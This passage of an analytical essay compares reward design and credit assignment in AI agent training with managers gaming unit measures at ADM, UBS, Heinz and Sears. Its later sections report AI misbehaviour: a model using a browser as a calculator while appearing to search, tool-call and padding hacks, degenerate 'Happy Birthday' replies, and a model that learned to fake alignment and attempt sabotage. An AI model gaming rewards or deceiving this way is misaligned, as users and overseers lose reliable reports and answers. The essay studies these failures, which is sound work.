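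- The trainer restores everything that can affect the rest of the run, including what the agent can't see.
- The agent could take either action in that state, and each action means the same thing whenever the trainer tries it.
- Both runs continue under the same rules, including the same model, the same limit on length and the same check of the final answer.

The proof applies equally to a single token, a tool call or a whole turn. Smaller units aren't inherently more accurate. Replacing one word of a search request measures a different effect from replacing the whole request, and reruns can measure either effect correctly.

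Smaller effects take more runs to detect, however. Suppose an action leads to success 60% of the time and its alternative 50% of the time. It takes about 200 pairs of independent reruns for the difference to equal two standard errors. If the difference is 5 percentage points instead of 10, it takes about 800. Dividing a run into smaller steps can therefore require many more reruns, because there are more steps to test and many of them will have smaller effects.

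Restoring the state is also difficult. A trainer can feed the earlier text back into the model, resume the model's exact internal state, or restore the outside environment, such as files and databases, and these are separate operations. Zhang cites a 2026 finding by Matteson that feeding the text back can add noise to credit estimates for tokens. Zhang therefore recommends repeating supposedly identical runs to see how much their results vary before attributing a difference to the action.

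Reruns don't remove Thomas's objection, because the effects they measure need not add up to the joint result. Even if headquarters could rerun a year without each division in turn, the drops in profit would still add up to more than the company's total profit.

### A hidden coin flip

Logs are a poor substitute for reruns when they leave out something important. Zhang proves that a log may not show whether an action helped or hurt. In the proof, a hidden coin flip determines the agent's action. Suppose the flip also determines the state of a database, and the agent searches the database after heads and answers from memory after tails. The text before its choice is always the same, and every run succeeds.

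Two explanations fit this log. In one, the database has new information after heads, so the agent's memory is out of date. In the other, the database is corrupted after tails, so searching it gives a wrong answer.

| Coin and action | In the log? | Result if memory is out of date after heads | Result if the database is corrupted after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, search | Yes | Success | Success |
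| Heads, memory | No | Failure | Success |
| Tails, search | No | Success | Failure |
| Tails, memory | Yes | Success | Success |
| **Success rate if the agent always searches** | – | 100% | 50% |
| **Success rate if the agent never searches** | – | 50% | 100% |

Searching raises the success rate by 50 percentage points under one explanation and lowers it by 50 under the other, but a million more runs would look the same under both. Recording every token, or even how the coin landed, wouldn't help, because the log would still contain no searches after tails and no answers from memory after heads.

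The trainer could tell these two explanations apart with one rerun, by restoring a run in which the coin came up heads and making the agent answer from memory. If the answer is wrong, memory was out of date and searching helps. If the answer is right, the database must be the problem.

Zhang notes that logs can sometimes identify an action's effect without reruns. This requires that the recorded state account for everything that influences both the choice of action and the result, and that the agent sometimes take each action in comparable states. More detailed records can help meet the first requirement but not the second, which depends on how the agent behaves.

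### Testing step scores against reruns

Zhang examined 42 methods closely. Of these, 32 address steps that are hard to check, and 19 address limited replay, where trainers can't repeat a run exactly while changing one thing. These counts don't show how common the problems are or how well the methods solve them, and the 42 methods were not a random sample.

When steps are hard to check, trainers rely on scores from judges and predictive models. If runs are also hard to replay, trainers can't easily find out whether those scores are right. Zhang accepts that an unchecked score can still be useful in training but argues that developers shouldn't present it as a measured effect.

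A direct test of finer measurement would use tasks that developers can restore completely to an earlier state, such as repairing software in an isolated copy of a computer system. Researchers would score the same runs by turn, by reasoning step and by token. They would then pick steps at random, replace each with a specified alternative, and continue both versions many times. For a fair comparison, they would add up the finer scores within each turn and check whether the totals predict the effect of replacing that turn more accurately than a single turn score does.

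Chen and colleagues compared C3's scores with fresh continuations. But they scored only whole messages, so the comparison doesn't show whether scoring smaller units would have been better.

Zhang recommends setting the acceptable error before such a test and rejecting a credit estimate that gets the direction of an effect wrong. To find out whether more accurate credit also produces better agents, researchers would need to train with each kind of score while keeping the model, data and number of runs the same.

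A company can run a slower version of this test. Before it drops a product because of the product's traced cost, it can predict which overhead will disappear, stop making the product at one plant, and compare that plant's spending with that of similar plants that still make it.

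## Whether company units distort the measure

Comparing plants in this way works only if their managers report spending honestly, and managers who want to keep a product have reason not to. Once people's pay or budgets depend on a figure, they may raise it in ways that don't help the company. They can change four things:

- The price: units change what one of them charges another.
- The timing: a unit moves sales or costs into the period where they do the most for its score.
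- The boundary between units: a unit leaves its costs with a neighbour or claims what the neighbour earned.
- The choice of work: a unit does the work that scores well instead of the work the company needs.

### A price that both sides wanted to lower

Archer-Daniels-Midland (ADM) has three segments. Ag Services & Oilseeds and Carbohydrate Solutions trade and process crops. Nutrition, the smallest, makes ingredients for food and animal feed. ADM created it in 2018 from businesses it had invested in since 2014, because investors valued a dollar of profit from such businesses more than a dollar from trading commodities. From January 2020 to July 2022, ADM repeatedly told investors that Nutrition's operating profit would grow by 15 to 20% a year.

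This difference in value gave managers a reason to move profit between segments. Suppose investors value a company at 15 times the profit of its ingredients segment plus 10 times the profit of everything else. Moving $20 million of profit into the ingredients segment then raises the company's value by $100 million, even though its total profit stays the same.

ADM stated in its financial statements that it recorded sales between segments at amounts "approximating market". Its accounting rules required segments to treat each other as they would treat outsiders, with each side acting in its own interest. The SEC found that managers broke these rules in three years when the Nutrition segment was in danger of missing its forecast.

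| Year | Segment that gave up profit | Amount | Nutrition's reported growth | Growth without the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Carbohydrate Solutions | $4.7 million | 23% | – |
| 2021 | Ag Services and Oilseeds | $20.7 million | 20% | 17% |
| 2022 | Carbohydrate Solutions | $2.5 million | 7% | 5% |
| | Ag Services and Oilseeds | $6.6 million | | |

The two changes in 2022 together produced the difference between 5% and 7%. The 2019 change included rebates that weren't in the original sales agreement, and it left Carbohydrate Solutions selling one product to Nutrition below cost.

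The largest change concerned white flake, a soybean product that Nutrition bought from Ag Services. In late 2020, the price of its raw material rose sharply. Some executives suggested lowering Nutrition's growth forecast. Instead, the two segments agreed on quarterly rebates large enough for Nutrition to meet it. According to the SEC, Nutrition's president, Vince Macciocchi, disliked the word "rebate" because it sounded like a gift. Vikram Luthar, then Nutrition's chief financial officer, preferred "risk sharing".

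In a separate lawsuit against Luthar, the SEC (2026) alleges that managers chose the amount before looking for a justification. In December 2020 Nutrition expected to miss its profit goal by about $5 million, and its managers planned a transfer of $5 million to $8 million. By the end of January the higher price threatened to cost Nutrition more than $20 million, and the managers increased the planned transfer to match. Nutrition's finance staff proposed an arrangement closer to what Ag Services offered outside customers, but it would have spread the money over two years. The complaint says Luthar rejected it because Nutrition needed the profit in 2021. If these allegations are right, the price depended on how far Nutrition was from its target rather than on what white flake was worth.

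A policy of using market prices for sales between units relies on a buyer who wants to pay less and a seller who wants to charge more. ADM's pay plans weakened the seller's incentive to charge more. In 2020 and 2021, Nutrition's profit growth counted towards cash bonuses and share awards for all eligible employees, including those who worked for other segments. Macciocchi told Luthar that these plans made an Ag Services executive "severely motivated" to help.

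Suppose the head of Ag Services earns a bonus of $1 for every $1,000 of that segment's profit, plus $50,000 if Nutrition reaches its target. By giving Nutrition $20.7 million, this manager loses $20,700 and gains $50,000. Nutrition's managers gain as well, so neither side has a reason to defend the market price. A bonus based on the whole company's profit would not have rewarded the rebate, because the rebate left that profit unchanged.

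But pay can't explain everything. Managers made the first change in 2019, while the link to Nutrition's growth that the SEC describes was in the pay plans for 2020 and 2021. A separate shareholder lawsuit suggests the same order of events. Bloomberg Law's *ADM Must Defend Against Investor Claims of Accounting Issues* (2025) reports that a judge let the suit proceed partly because, two years after the alleged fraud started, executives had built a pay structure that benefited from it. The SEC also alleges that managers in the other segments knew top executives expected them to help Nutrition when asked.

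The other segments eventually resisted. In 2022, an Ag Services executive told Macciocchi that "the charitable bank is closed". Macciocchi wrote that he had told Luthar that Nutrition should accept its own results. Another executive at first refused to approve a retroactive rebate, then approved one of $2.5 million. The changes that year totaled less than half of those in 2021, and Nutrition missed its target.

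ADM agreed in January 2026 to pay a $40 million penalty. Macciocchi agreed to pay about $530,000 in penalties, returned gains and interest, and Ray Young, ADM's former chief financial officer, agreed to pay about $650,000. The SEC found that Macciocchi helped lead some of the changes and that Young negligently approved some of them. All three settled without admitting or denying the findings. According to Bloomberg Government's *ADM to Pay $40 Million to Settle SEC Accounting Fraud Probe* (2026), ADM said the Department of Justice had closed its own investigation.

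Luthar did not settle. CFO Dive reports that in his answer to the lawsuit, filed on March 27, 2026, he denied the central allegations and argued that he had reasonably relied on accountants and auditors inside and outside ADM. His lawyer had earlier told CFO Dive that the company considered and approved the transactions openly and in good faith.

### A price that headquarters set too low

At the Swiss bank UBS, headquarters itself set the wrong price for money. Before 2008, UBS built and sold collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are pools of debts divided into layers. The lowest layers take the first losses. The highest layer, called "super senior", was rated AAA, the top credit rating, and paid so little interest that few outside investors wanted it. UBS's trading desk kept many of these super senior layers.

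The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), which confirmed the findings of UBS's own inquiry, reports that the desk's holdings of them reached $50 billion. UBS eventually wrote them down by about $21.7 billion, its largest single source of losses in the crisis.

Until the summer of 2007, UBS lent money to all its businesses on the same terms. These terms reflected the bank's high credit rating and were cheaper than those its competitors gave their own businesses. A desk paid the same to fund assets that would be hard to sell as assets it could sell in a day.

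Suppose the desk's $50 billion of securities earns 5.3% a year. The table compares a cheap internal rate of 5.1% with a rate of 5.5% that reflects the bank's actual cost of tying up money in such assets.

| Millions of dollars a year | Funding at 5.1% | Funding at 5.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Interest earned | 2,650 | 2,650 |
| Funding cost | 2,550 | 2,750 |
| **Desk's profit** | **100** | **−100** |

The low rate turns a loss into a profit, but the margin is so thin that the desk must hold a great deal to earn a worthwhile amount. At a profit of $100 million a year, earning back the $21.7 billion would take 217 years.

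A wrong internal price can misassign credit even when nobody is trying to cheat. UBS's April 2008 report to shareholders acknowledged that its bonuses did not distinguish between returns from a trader's skill and returns from the bank's cheap funding. But the Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that managers knowingly took incalculable risks just to earn higher bonuses. The desk added to its holdings in the second quarter of 2007, which suggests that its managers believed them to be safe.

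A better price might not have prevented the losses, which the commission didn't attribute to any single cause. UBS's risk models treated the securities as almost riskless because of their rating. Its reports to senior managers left out positions that it considered hedged, even where the hedge covered only the first 2 to 4% of losses. A funding charge based on the same risk models would also have been too low. A charge based on how long the desk held the assets, or a limit on their total value, would have worked better because neither required an estimate of their risk. UBS's managers were comfortable with a uniform rate because they trusted the bank's risk controls to catch anything dangerous.

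UBS made a related mistake with the unit that managed its cash reserve. The unit's job was to hold assets that the bank could sell quickly in an emergency, but UBS also made it a profit centre. Suppose such a unit holds $30 billion, pays 5% for the money and can earn 4.8% on government bonds. It reports a loss of $60 million a year if it does its job properly and buys the bonds, but a profit of $60 million if it buys asset-backed securities that pay 5.2%.

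The cost of holding safe assets is like an insurance premium, and a unit measured by its profit has a reason to stop paying it. UBS's unit held about $30 billion of asset-backed securities in June 2007, partly to avoid reporting such a loss. Its managers assumed they could sell the securities within a month at an acceptable price, but they couldn't when the crisis came. FX Markets' *Carry trades added to UBS subprime woes* reports that the unit accounted for about 10% of the $18.7 billion that UBS wrote down in 2007.

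### Moving profit between periods

H. J. Heinz, the US food company, gave its divisions considerable independence in the 1970s and rewarded their managers for reaching yearly profit targets. In 1979 it disclosed that some divisions had been moving profit between years since 1972. In a good year, a division paid a supplier, such as an advertising agency, for services it hadn't yet received. The supplier provided the services or returned the money the following year.

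Suppose a division has a profit target of 100 each year, and its manager receives a fixed bonus for reaching it. The manager expects the division to earn 110 this year and 95 next year, so she pays 8 of next year's advertising bill early.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total | Bonuses earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True profit | 110 | 95 | 205 | 1 |
| Profit after paying 8 early | 102 | 103 | 205 | 2 |

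The company earns the same total and pays one extra bonus. Misinforming headquarters may do more harm. The division's true profit fell by 14%, but it reported a small increase, so nobody at headquarters asks what went wrong.

The manager gains from moving profit because the bonus jumps at the target. Jensen (2003), in *Paying People to Lie*, proposes paying the same amount for every dollar of profit instead, whatever the target. If the bonus is a fraction *b* of profit, and the manager moves an amount *m* from the first year to the second, the total bonus is

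*b*(profit₁ − *m*) + *b*(profit₂ + *m*) = *b*(profit₁ + profit₂)

Under a straight-line bonus, moving profit between periods no longer changes a manager's total bonus. A manager who expects to leave, or who wants the money sooner, would still have a reason to bring profit forward. Managers would also still have a reason to distort the prices divisions charge each other, because they would gain from every dollar of profit moved from another division to their own.

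Timing can cost much more when it changes the deals a company makes with its customers. *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) studied salespeople at a leading vendor of business software. The vendor's commission rate rose as a salesperson sold more within a quarter, so a deal was worth more to a salesperson in a quarter with other large sales.

For example, suppose the commission is 5% on the first $1 million of sales in a quarter and 15% on anything above that. A salesperson has already sold $1 million this quarter. Another customer is willing to pay $500,000 next quarter but would sign now if given a 20% discount.

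| | Sign now | Wait until next quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $400,000 | $500,000 |
| Commission | $60,000 | $25,000 |
| Left for the vendor | $340,000 | $475,000 |

If the deal would otherwise be the salesperson's first of next quarter, signing it now earns the salesperson an extra $35,000 and costs the vendor $135,000. With a flat commission of 10%, the salesperson would earn $40,000 by signing now and $50,000 by waiting, so would prefer to wait.

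Larkin found that salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when they had a financial reason to close a deal. He estimated that this mispricing cost the vendor 6 to 8% of revenue. He also tested whether the vendor's own reasons for charging customers different prices explained the pattern, and found that they didn't.

The estimate comes from one company, and it measures the cost of the distortion, not the net cost of the commission scheme. Steep commissions may also attract better salespeople and lead people to work harder. If mispricing costs the vendor 7% of the revenue it would otherwise collect, the scheme still increases revenue as long as it leads to at least 7.5% more sales at normal prices than a flat commission would (1.075 × 0.93 ≈ 1). To be profitable, it would have to increase sales further to cover the extra commissions.

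### Competing units at Sears

Edward Lampert, the hedge fund manager who combined the retailers Kmart and Sears in 2005, reorganized the company in 2008 into more than 30 units, each with its own president and profit account. According to former executives cited in *At Sears, Eddie Lampert's Warring Divisions Model Adds to the Troubles* (Kimes, 2013), the units began to compete for space and money instead of cooperating to bring customers into the stores.

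Some of the reported problems arose between units. The clothing unit cut its staff in the stores, knowing that salespeople from other departments would have to help its customers. This reduced its costs, while the other units lost some of their salespeople's time without being paid for it. If cutting a worker saves 20 an hour and the other departments lose 25 an hour in profit from missed sales, the clothing unit's score rises by 20 while the company loses 5.

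Other problems concerned which work units chose to do. Sears gave its Kenmore appliance brand its own unit. The unit that sold appliances had to pay the brand unit a fee for each Kenmore product, so it could earn more by promoting outside brands. Suppose a Kenmore refrigerator brings the company a profit of 100, of which 30 goes to the brand unit as a fee, and an outside brand's refrigerator brings a profit of 80. The appliance unit keeps 70 from the Kenmore and 80 from the other, so it gives the better display space to the outside brand. The company makes 20 less on each customer who switches. The fee does the same harm as any transfer price set above marginal cost.

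Sears defended the arrangement by arguing that decentralized organizations produce better information over time. That is a reasonable argument for separate profit accounts, but it is weaker for units that share stores, staff and customers, because more of what each unit does affects the others.

Sears filed for bankruptcy in 2018, but its divisional structure may have had little to do with it. The company had been losing customers to other retailers for years, and it spent little on its stores. The reports of quarrels between units come mainly from former employees. They help show how separate profit accounts can lead units to work against each other, but they don't show how much money Sears lost as a result.

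### Which distortions an audit can find

Some of these distortions put false or unsupported figures in the accounts, while others change what people do but leave the accounts accurate. Auditors are much more likely to find the first kind.

| Case | What units changed | Effect on the company's total profit | Evidence an auditor could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADM | Price, and timing in 2022 | None directly | Rebates that no contract required |
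| Heinz | Timing | Little | Payments for services not yet received |
| UBS | Choice of work, encouraged by a low internal price | Large losses | None, because the desk followed the funding rules |
| Software vendor | Timing and customer prices | A cost of 6 to 8% of revenue | Little, because each discount looked ordinary |
| Sears | Boundary and choice of work | Unknown | None, because units could decide their own staffing and displays |

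ADM and Heinz mostly moved profit they had already earned. ADM's shareholders still lost money when its share price fell 24% on the first trading day after it announced an internal investigation in January 2024. UBS and the software vendor lost money directly because people made worse decisions. These are only a few cases, but it makes sense that the more expensive distortions would be harder to detect, since a manager who makes a bad but permitted decision has nothing to hide.

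Stricter accounting rules may lead managers to change their decisions instead of their reports. *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) reports a survey of about 400 financial executives, in which 80% said they would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. More than half said they would delay a new project, even if this sacrificed some value. Such cuts raise this year's profit without misreporting it, but may reduce later profits by much more.

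### How common distortion is

Supporters of unit measures can fairly object that these cases were selected because they were failures. A company whose divisions report honestly does not attract regulators or journalists. Five cases from thousands of companies over several decades can show how distortion happens, but not how often. The selection also leaves out small distortions, which may never come to light. Heinz's practice lasted about seven years before the company disclosed it.

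A distorted measure can still be informative. Nutrition's profit grew by 17% in 2021, so a reader who believed the reported 20% would have been right that the segment was growing quickly. In 2022, both the reported 7% and the true 5% were well below the target. The changes that year added $9.1 million to a segment profit of more than $700 million. A small change can matter a great deal when a bonus depends on reaching an exact target, but less when headquarters uses the figure to decide where to invest.

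Three studies provide evidence that doesn't depend on scandals. The most relevant is *Earnings-based bonus plans and earnings management by business-unit managers* (Guidry, Leone and Rock, 1999), which examined the business units of one large conglomerate. The conglomerate's bonus plan paid managers nothing for profit below a minimum and nothing extra for profit above a maximum. A manager far below the minimum or above the maximum could therefore gain by moving profit into the next year. A manager between the two could gain by reporting more profit in the current year.

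Guidry and colleagues studied accruals, the parts of profit that depend on accounting estimates, such as how many customers won't pay, rather than on cash. They found that managers adjusted these estimates in whichever direction would maximize their bonuses. The company wasn't selected for known cheating, so the study suggests that the behaviour is fairly ordinary. But it covers only one company, whose bonus plan rewarded this behaviour, so it can't show how common the behaviour is elsewhere.

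Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, found signs that people at US manufacturing companies time sales around the financial year. Companies end their financial years in different months, so Oyer could separate the effect of a company's year-end from seasonal demand. Sales tended to be higher at the end of a company's financial year and lower at the start than in the middle, as one would expect if salespeople and managers brought sales forward to meet yearly targets. Some of the increase might also come from people working harder as the deadline approaches, but that would explain the drop afterwards only if they then relaxed.

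*Earnings Quality* (Dichev, Graham and colleagues, 2013), a survey of 169 chief financial officers, comes closest to estimating a base rate. On average, the respondents thought that about 20% of companies manage earnings to misrepresent their performance in any given period, and that these companies typically misstate earnings per share by about 10%. These figures are informed people's estimates about other companies, and they concern the profit that companies report to investors. The rate within companies could be higher, because outside auditors pay less attention to how a company divides its profit between units, or lower, because headquarters knows the business better than investors do.

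Companies' continued use of unit measures is weaker evidence for the measures than it first appears. DuPont adopted return on investment more than a century ago, and most large companies still judge divisions by some measure of profit. If distortion regularly cost more than the measures were worth, some companies would probably abandon them and outperform their competitors. But a company can't easily see what distortion costs it, as UBS discovered, and the managers who would have to report the problem often have bonuses that depend on the measure. Headquarters also needs some way to compare divisions, and it may keep a flawed measure because the alternatives, such as supervisors' judgement, are flawed too.

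## Whether AI components distort their rewards

OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for information. OpenAI's researchers call this calculator hacking. It matters because people may trust an answer more if they think the model looked something up.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to forecast how often OpenAI's models would misbehave in this and 19 other ways. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and used a third model to label any misbehaviour. After release, they labelled real replies the same way. For GPT-5.4, they forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute this error, their largest, mainly to differences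 between the simulation and the live product, and suspect the main difference was in the software they used to generate replies.

A rate of 35.2 per 100,000 is about one reply in 2,800, and more than three times GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0. The rate must be higher among replies that use the browser, since the others can't contain this behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists the behaviour among the kinds of deception that OpenAI checked for before release, and concludes from those checks that very significant increases in misbehaviour were unlikely. OpenAI therefore greatly underestimated this distortion, even though it had tested for it.

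### Rewarding the call instead of the result

Williams and colleagues don't explain how the habit arose, but a reward for using the browser would be enough to produce it. Suppose a trainer gives 1 for a right answer and another 0.1 for any use of the browser. The model gets a simple sum right in all four attempts, but types it into the browser in two of them. Those two attempts earn 1.1 and the others earn 1. The mean reward is 1.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the attempts with the browser get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1.

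Without the bonus, every advantage would be zero. The bonus makes training push the model towards using the browser as strongly as it would push the model towards right answers on a question it got right half the time. Cutting the bonus to 0.01 would not weaken this push, because the calculation divides by the standard deviation. The bonus matters less when some attempts are right and others wrong, so it has the most influence on questions the model can already answer, where the tool is least useful.

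A real search would earn the same 0.1, but it might return a page that misleads the model. Typing a sum into the browser carries little risk of that. Counting calls is also much easier than judging what each one contributed.

*Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that when a trainer rewarded every tool call by a model that answers questions about images, the model made a very large number of calls, many of them redundant.

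A badly designed tool score can also discourage tool use. *S1-VL* (2026) describes a model that answers scientific questions about images. Its original tool score was perfect if it made no calls, so it learned never to use its tools. The developers changed the score to give nothing for no calls, full marks for one call and less for two or more, and added a bonus for using any tool. The model then kept using its tools, but the new score also rewards one call on a question that needs none.

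### Adding up the scores of steps

A trainer who scores each step of a solution must also decide how to combine the scores. Reinforcement learning normally adds them up, crediting each step with its own score plus the scores of the steps after it. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue that adding the scores is the main reason models learn to exploit them. They propose judging a solution by its weakest step instead.

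Suppose a process reward model gives high scores to steps that restate the problem, because nothing in them is wrong.

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Correct, with five restatements | the same, plus five of 0.9 | 7.8 | 0.7 |
| Wrong | 0.9, 0.9, −0.8 | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| Wrong, with five restatements | the same, plus five of 0.9 | 5.5 | −0.8 |

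If the trainer adds up the scores for each step, a wrong solution padded with extra good steps can beat a short correct one. Scoring a solution by its weakest step removes this advantage, because extra good steps can't raise the lowest score.

In Cheng and colleagues' method, if step *w* of an *n*-step solution has the lowest score, then

credit for step *t* = min(*r*ₜ, …, *r*ₙ) if *t* ≤ *w*, and 0 if *t* > *w*

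where *r*ₜ is the score of step *t*. The steps before the weakest one share its score because they led up to it. The steps after it get no credit because they can't change the lowest score.

To test this, Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on solutions whose steps people had marked for correctness. They then used it to train several small language models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. The table shows the average scores of one of these models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on five mathematics tests.

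| Training reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 39.5 |
| Sum of step scores | about 30 |
| Weakest step | 49.3 |
| Final answer only | 48.3 |
| Weakest step, plus the final answer on a tenth of the problems | 53.3 |

With summed step scores, training collapsed after only 25 updates. The process reward model gave its highest scores to steps that planned a solution, so summing encouraged the model being trained to plan without solving anything. Adding final-answer rewards on a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse.

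Weakest-step scoring did much better, but it only delayed the exploitation. After about 270 updates, the step scores kept rising while the share of right answers fell sharply. The model had learned to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model scores a solution from left to right, so it gave these replies high scores even though no solution followed. The 49.3 in the table comes from the best version of the model that Cheng and colleagues saved during training, so it doesn't reflect this later failure.

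Adding final-answer rewards to weakest-step scoring kept training stable and gave the highest average across the five tests. But most of the combination's lead comes from one test of 40 problems, where it scored 82.5% and each method alone scored 60%. On the other four tests, it averaged about 46%, compared with about 45% for each method alone. The evidence for the combination is still reasonable, because it also did best on the two other models, by 2 to 3 points.

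Weakest-step scoring suits mathematics because one false step can ruin a whole solution. It may suit research agents less well. A failed search does little harm if the agent tries again, but this rule would give the whole run the failed search's low score.

### Failures in teams of agents

Zhang's survey of agent teams lists five kinds of reward hacking. One is the spurious parallelism that the Kimi Team designed its rewards to prevent. The others are redundant tool calls, padded messages, judges that drift along with the models they score, and free-riding. Zhang states that researchers have reported all five in published work and directly measured at least two, but doesn't say which.

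The evidence is strongest for redundant tool calls, which single-agent experiments have produced by changing only the reward. For teams, Zhang cites two 2025 methods, one by Mo and colleagues and one by Luo and colleagues, that make the reward for tool use depend on the task's result.

Rewarding each message can encourage padding, just as rewarding each step can. If a judge gives 0.2 for each relevant message and the trainer adds the scores, an agent that splits one useful message into three earns 0.6 instead of 0.2. Zhang reports that agents in debate systems have padded their messages, but gives no rates. A 2026 method by Salimi and colleagues rewards agents for how the debate is resolved instead of how much they write.

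Judge drift can occur when the judge and the agents are models from the same family. Zhang warns that the two can change together until the judge's scores no longer carry information. Zhang calls this "verifier collusion", but it can happen without any agreement between them. If both accept the same bad argument, the agents will get more reward by using it.

Cheng and colleagues measured a related failure, in which a process reward model's scores rose as the share of right answers fell. They had built the reward model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was also one of the models they trained. The reward model stayed fixed, so this shows a model exploiting its judge rather than the two drifting together. Most of the remedies Zhang found for judge drift are tests that detect it. An exception is a 2025 method by Peng and colleagues, which trains a judge of formal mathematics against the proof checker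 Lean, whose results don't depend on another model's judgment.

Zhang points to SHARP as a method designed to prevent free-riding. Most worker calls in SHARP's trained system appeared to make no difference to the result. But this doesn't show how much free-riding a shared reward causes, because SHARP had already adjusted the workers' rewards for their contributions.

### Rewarding tool use only when the answer is right

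Developers can reply that most of these problems come from a careless reward, and that the remedy is to reward tool use only when the final answer is right. The best evidence for this comes from Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OpenReward*. They trained a model to decide which of two long answers was better, using searches of Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical research. The model earned 1 for the right decision and up to 0.5 more for choosing suitable tools. Hu and colleagues compared three ways of rewarding it:

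- With a reward only for the right decision, the model avoided searching, gave shorter responses and performed noticeably worse.
- With a separate tool reward, which the model could earn even if its decision was wrong, it searched far too much.
- With a tool reward that it could earn only if its decision was right, it avoided this excessive searching.

The first result shows why developers don't drop the tool reward. But the model had only two answers to choose from, so it could guess correctly half the time. This may have given it an unusually strong incentive not to search.

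The advantage formula shows what the condition achieves. Suppose a model attempts a question four times and earns a tool bonus of 0.5 in two attempts. The table gives the advantage of those two.

| Results of the four attempts | Bonus paid regardless of the answer | Bonus paid only for right answers |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong | +1 | 0 |
| All right | +1 | +1 |

The condition stops training from encouraging searches that accompany wrong answers. But it has no effect when every answer is right, so training can still encourage a needless search when the model would have answered correctly without it.

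This pattern appears in experiments. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) tested a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used a tool for zooming in on part of an image. The bonus substantially increased the number of tool calls. Some calls helped, but the model also made more harmful calls on problems it could solve without the tool. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) tested a similar bonus, also given only for right answers. Tool use rose rapidly, but accuracy on a spatial reasoning test increased only modestly, to 59.9%.

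The condition can also make a model too cautious. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, a model that earned tool rewards only through its final answer made relatively few tool calls and explored less. Training worked better in two stages, the first rewarding tool skills directly and the second rewarding only right answers. In the second stage, the model still made about three to five calls per question, compared with about one for a model rewarded only for right answers throughout.

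A right answer doesn't show that the model used what its tools returned. In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe "tool-call hacking", in which a model makes valid calls and answers correctly, but its reasoning doesn't depend on the results. They found it in research agents trained with rewards for correctly formatted output and right answers. Some agents relied on very few of their tools, and one sent 94.6% of its calls to web search. Relying on a few tools is weak evidence of hacking by itself, because web search may have been the best tool for most of the questions. A better test is to change what a tool returns and see whether the model's reasoning changes too.

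Ma and colleagues built this test into training. After each tool call, their agent states whether the results were helpful and cites the passages it used. The trainer sometimes replaces cited passages with unrelated text and checks whether the agent becomes less confident that the results were helpful. If the agent had called the results unhelpful, the trainer instead inserts a relevant-looking passage, which should raise its confidence. The agent also earns a reward if the cited evidence supports its answer, but this reward counts for less as the agent's answers improve.

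Adding a useless tool lowered the resulting agent's score less than it lowered the score of DeepResearcher, an agent trained with the usual rewards. On a set of biomedical questions, the agent built by Ma and colleagues fell from 45.6 to 43.9, while DeepResearcher fell from 38.9 to 31.8. But Ma and colleagues' agent had first learned from example runs written by GPT-5, which may account for part of its advantage.

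Another option is to penalize needless calls. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), a small language model judges whether a competent model could have answered the question without each call, and if so, the trainer subtracts a penalty from the reward. The trainer gives no bonus for necessary calls, so the agent can't gain by making more of them. This would remove the incentive to make calls on questions the model can already answer, but it brings back the problem of relying on a judge.

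Even a check of the final answer can miss serious problems. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave step scores twice their usual weight, and the model began producing long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The checker accepted them, and training collapsed within five updates. When the researchers added a rule that marked highly repetitive solutions as wrong, the model learned to repeat itself in ways the rule didn't detect.

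### When exploiting rewards leads to other misbehaviour

Most of these failures waste computation or lower the quality of answers, but learning to exploit rewards can have wider effects. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a language model information about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training where such cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' aims, and attempt sabotage while working as a programming agent.

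Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Three measures were effective: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. With the third measure, the model still learned to cheat, but learning to cheat no longer led to the other misbehaviour.

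MacDiarmid and colleagues deliberately taught the model about cheating, so their result doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training. The cheating they studied was also more blatant than making an unnecessary search, and there is little reason to think that every redundant tool call makes a model more likely to attempt sabotage. But the result is a good reason to fix rewards that a model can earn by cheating, even when the cheating itself does little harm.

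### Which company distortions these failures resemble

Most of these failures resemble company units that choose work because it scores well.

| AI failure | Closest company case | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking and redundant tool calls | Phony accounts at Wells Fargo | The reward counts an activity, whether or not it is useful |
| Padding with extra steps or messages | UBS's holdings of super senior securities | Many small gains hide a serious weakness |
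| Never using tools because no calls scores perfectly | A successful division that rejects good projects to protect its ROI | Doing less protects the score |
| Judge drift | UBS's reliance on AAA ratings | The check shares the errors of what it is checking |
| Free-riding | The clothing unit at Sears, which relied on other departments' staff | One unit benefits from work that others do |
| Repeating text in ways a rule doesn't detect | Executives who cut research to meet an earnings target | Blocking one distortion leads to another |
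| Replying "Happy Birthday" to a mathematics problem | None | – |
| Cheating that leads to sabotage | None | – |

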